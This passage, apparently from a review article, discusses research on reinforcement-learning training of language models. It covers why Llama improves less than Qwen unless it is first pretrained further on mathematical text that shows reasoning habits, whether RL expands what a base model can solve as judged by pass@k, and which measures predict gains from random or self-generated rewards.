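The primers used the same game as the test, so the researchers also tried more general training data. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and others that showed few of them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. They continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, then trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen after training on the pages with the habits but improved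 little after training on the others. The two sets had the same format and length, so neither the format nor the amount of mathematics can account for the difference.

### More mathematics before reinforcement learning

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a much larger change to Llama. When they trained the 3B Llama base model on math problems with GRPO, it typically opened with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B's solutions gradually grew longer and its scores rose.

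Llama's pretraining was continued on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then produced significant gains when the text came from MegaMath-Web-Pro, but only marginal ones when it came from FineMath-4plus, where the model still repeated itself up to the output limit. The quality of the text therefore mattered, as well as exposure to more mathematics.

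In the final version, Llama was trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then on another 20 billion that included worked solutions. The branch with long solutions matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning. Many of those solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and some of the problem sets come from the same sources as the benchmarks. The experiment shows that a Llama model can become as trainable as Qwen, but it doesn't show that ordinary web text would be enough to achieve this.

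In both interventions, the model acquires the ability before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning brings out backtracking in the modified Llama, the habit was there only because the researchers had just trained it in. Qwen may have acquired similar habits during pretraining, but this is inferred from its behavior, since Alibaba hasn't released the pretraining data.

Neither team tested random or incorrect rewards. They explain why some models learn more than others from correct rewards, but the reasons may be different when the rewards are random or incorrect. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with self-generated rewards on a further-pretrained Llama comes closest to connecting the two cases. A more direct test would use coin-flip rewards to train Gandhi and colleagues' two versions of Llama, one already trained on pages with the habits and the other on pages without them.

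### Can training go beyond the base model?

A base model's abilities might set an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Yue and colleagues argued for such a limit in a 2025 paper. They found that base models match their trained versions when both get enough attempts at each question. On this view, training makes a model more reliable but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve. The opposing view is that longer training, or training with a better signal, does expand that range.

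In *Mirage or Method?*, Qwen appears to have learned from training on SynLogic puzzles. Its score rose from 1.5% to 42.6% when it was trained with correct answers. Before training, the most common of its 16 answers to each puzzle was right only 2.2% of the time, so giving its usual answers more consistently would explain little of the gain.

But the model must have solved some puzzles by itself at the start, or it would have had no successes to learn from. Early in training, whole batches often contained no success. Which side the result supports depends on *k*, the number of attempts. A model that solves a puzzle once in 100 tries has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256 of 92%. Most such puzzles therefore count as beyond the base model when *k* is 16, but nearly all count as within its reach when *k* is 256.

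A 1% success rate may be too low to count as a practical ability, but it matters for the theory because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to strengthen. What the model learns from easier puzzles can also transfer to ones it never solved. To show this, researchers would have to count the problems that the model never solved in a very large number of attempts before training but solves regularly afterward.

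The evidence suggests that training on weak signals shrinks the set of problems a model can solve, as one would expect from sharpening. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with self-generated rewards in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve 0.7%, while pass@1 held steady or rose. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on the model's own wrong answers lowered pass@k below the base model's for every *k* above 1.

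### Predicting the gain in advance

A model's starting score is a poor guide to how much it will improve. Qwen2.5-7B started higher on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, than on MATH-500 (45.2% against 40.8%), but training with random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points and raised its MATH-500 score by 16.7. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that versions of Llama trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematics scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterward.

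Pass@k is more informative because it counts abilities that a model shows only occasionally, but it needs to be read alongside pass@1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 86.4% of KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions correctly before training, so its pass@k there was necessarily high. Random rewards still added less than a point because the model had little left to gain. A large gap between the two scores should be a better sign that a weak signal will help, though a bad prompt can also create such a gap by making a capable model answer erratically.

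Two other candidates are He et al.'s Model Collapse Step, which they tested on only seven models, and Gandhi et al.'s four habits. The evidence that the habits cause improvement is stronger because Gandhi et al. added them deliberately, but it comes mainly from one arithmetic game. Different habits might matter in other tasks, as code reasoning did for Qwen2.5-Math.

All these predictors are hard to test because the studies cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. A predictor that seems to work across these studies may only separate Qwen models from other models.

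Two studies of self-generated rewards, by He and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, used Qwen3 models, which extends the evidence to a newer generation but not to another model family. For random rewards, the most useful newer case is OLMo 3. The Allen Institute saw no improvement on it, but Mao and colleagues saw large gains in some runs. The two teams used different tasks and stages of training, so knowing which model was trained isn't enough to predict whether random rewards will help.
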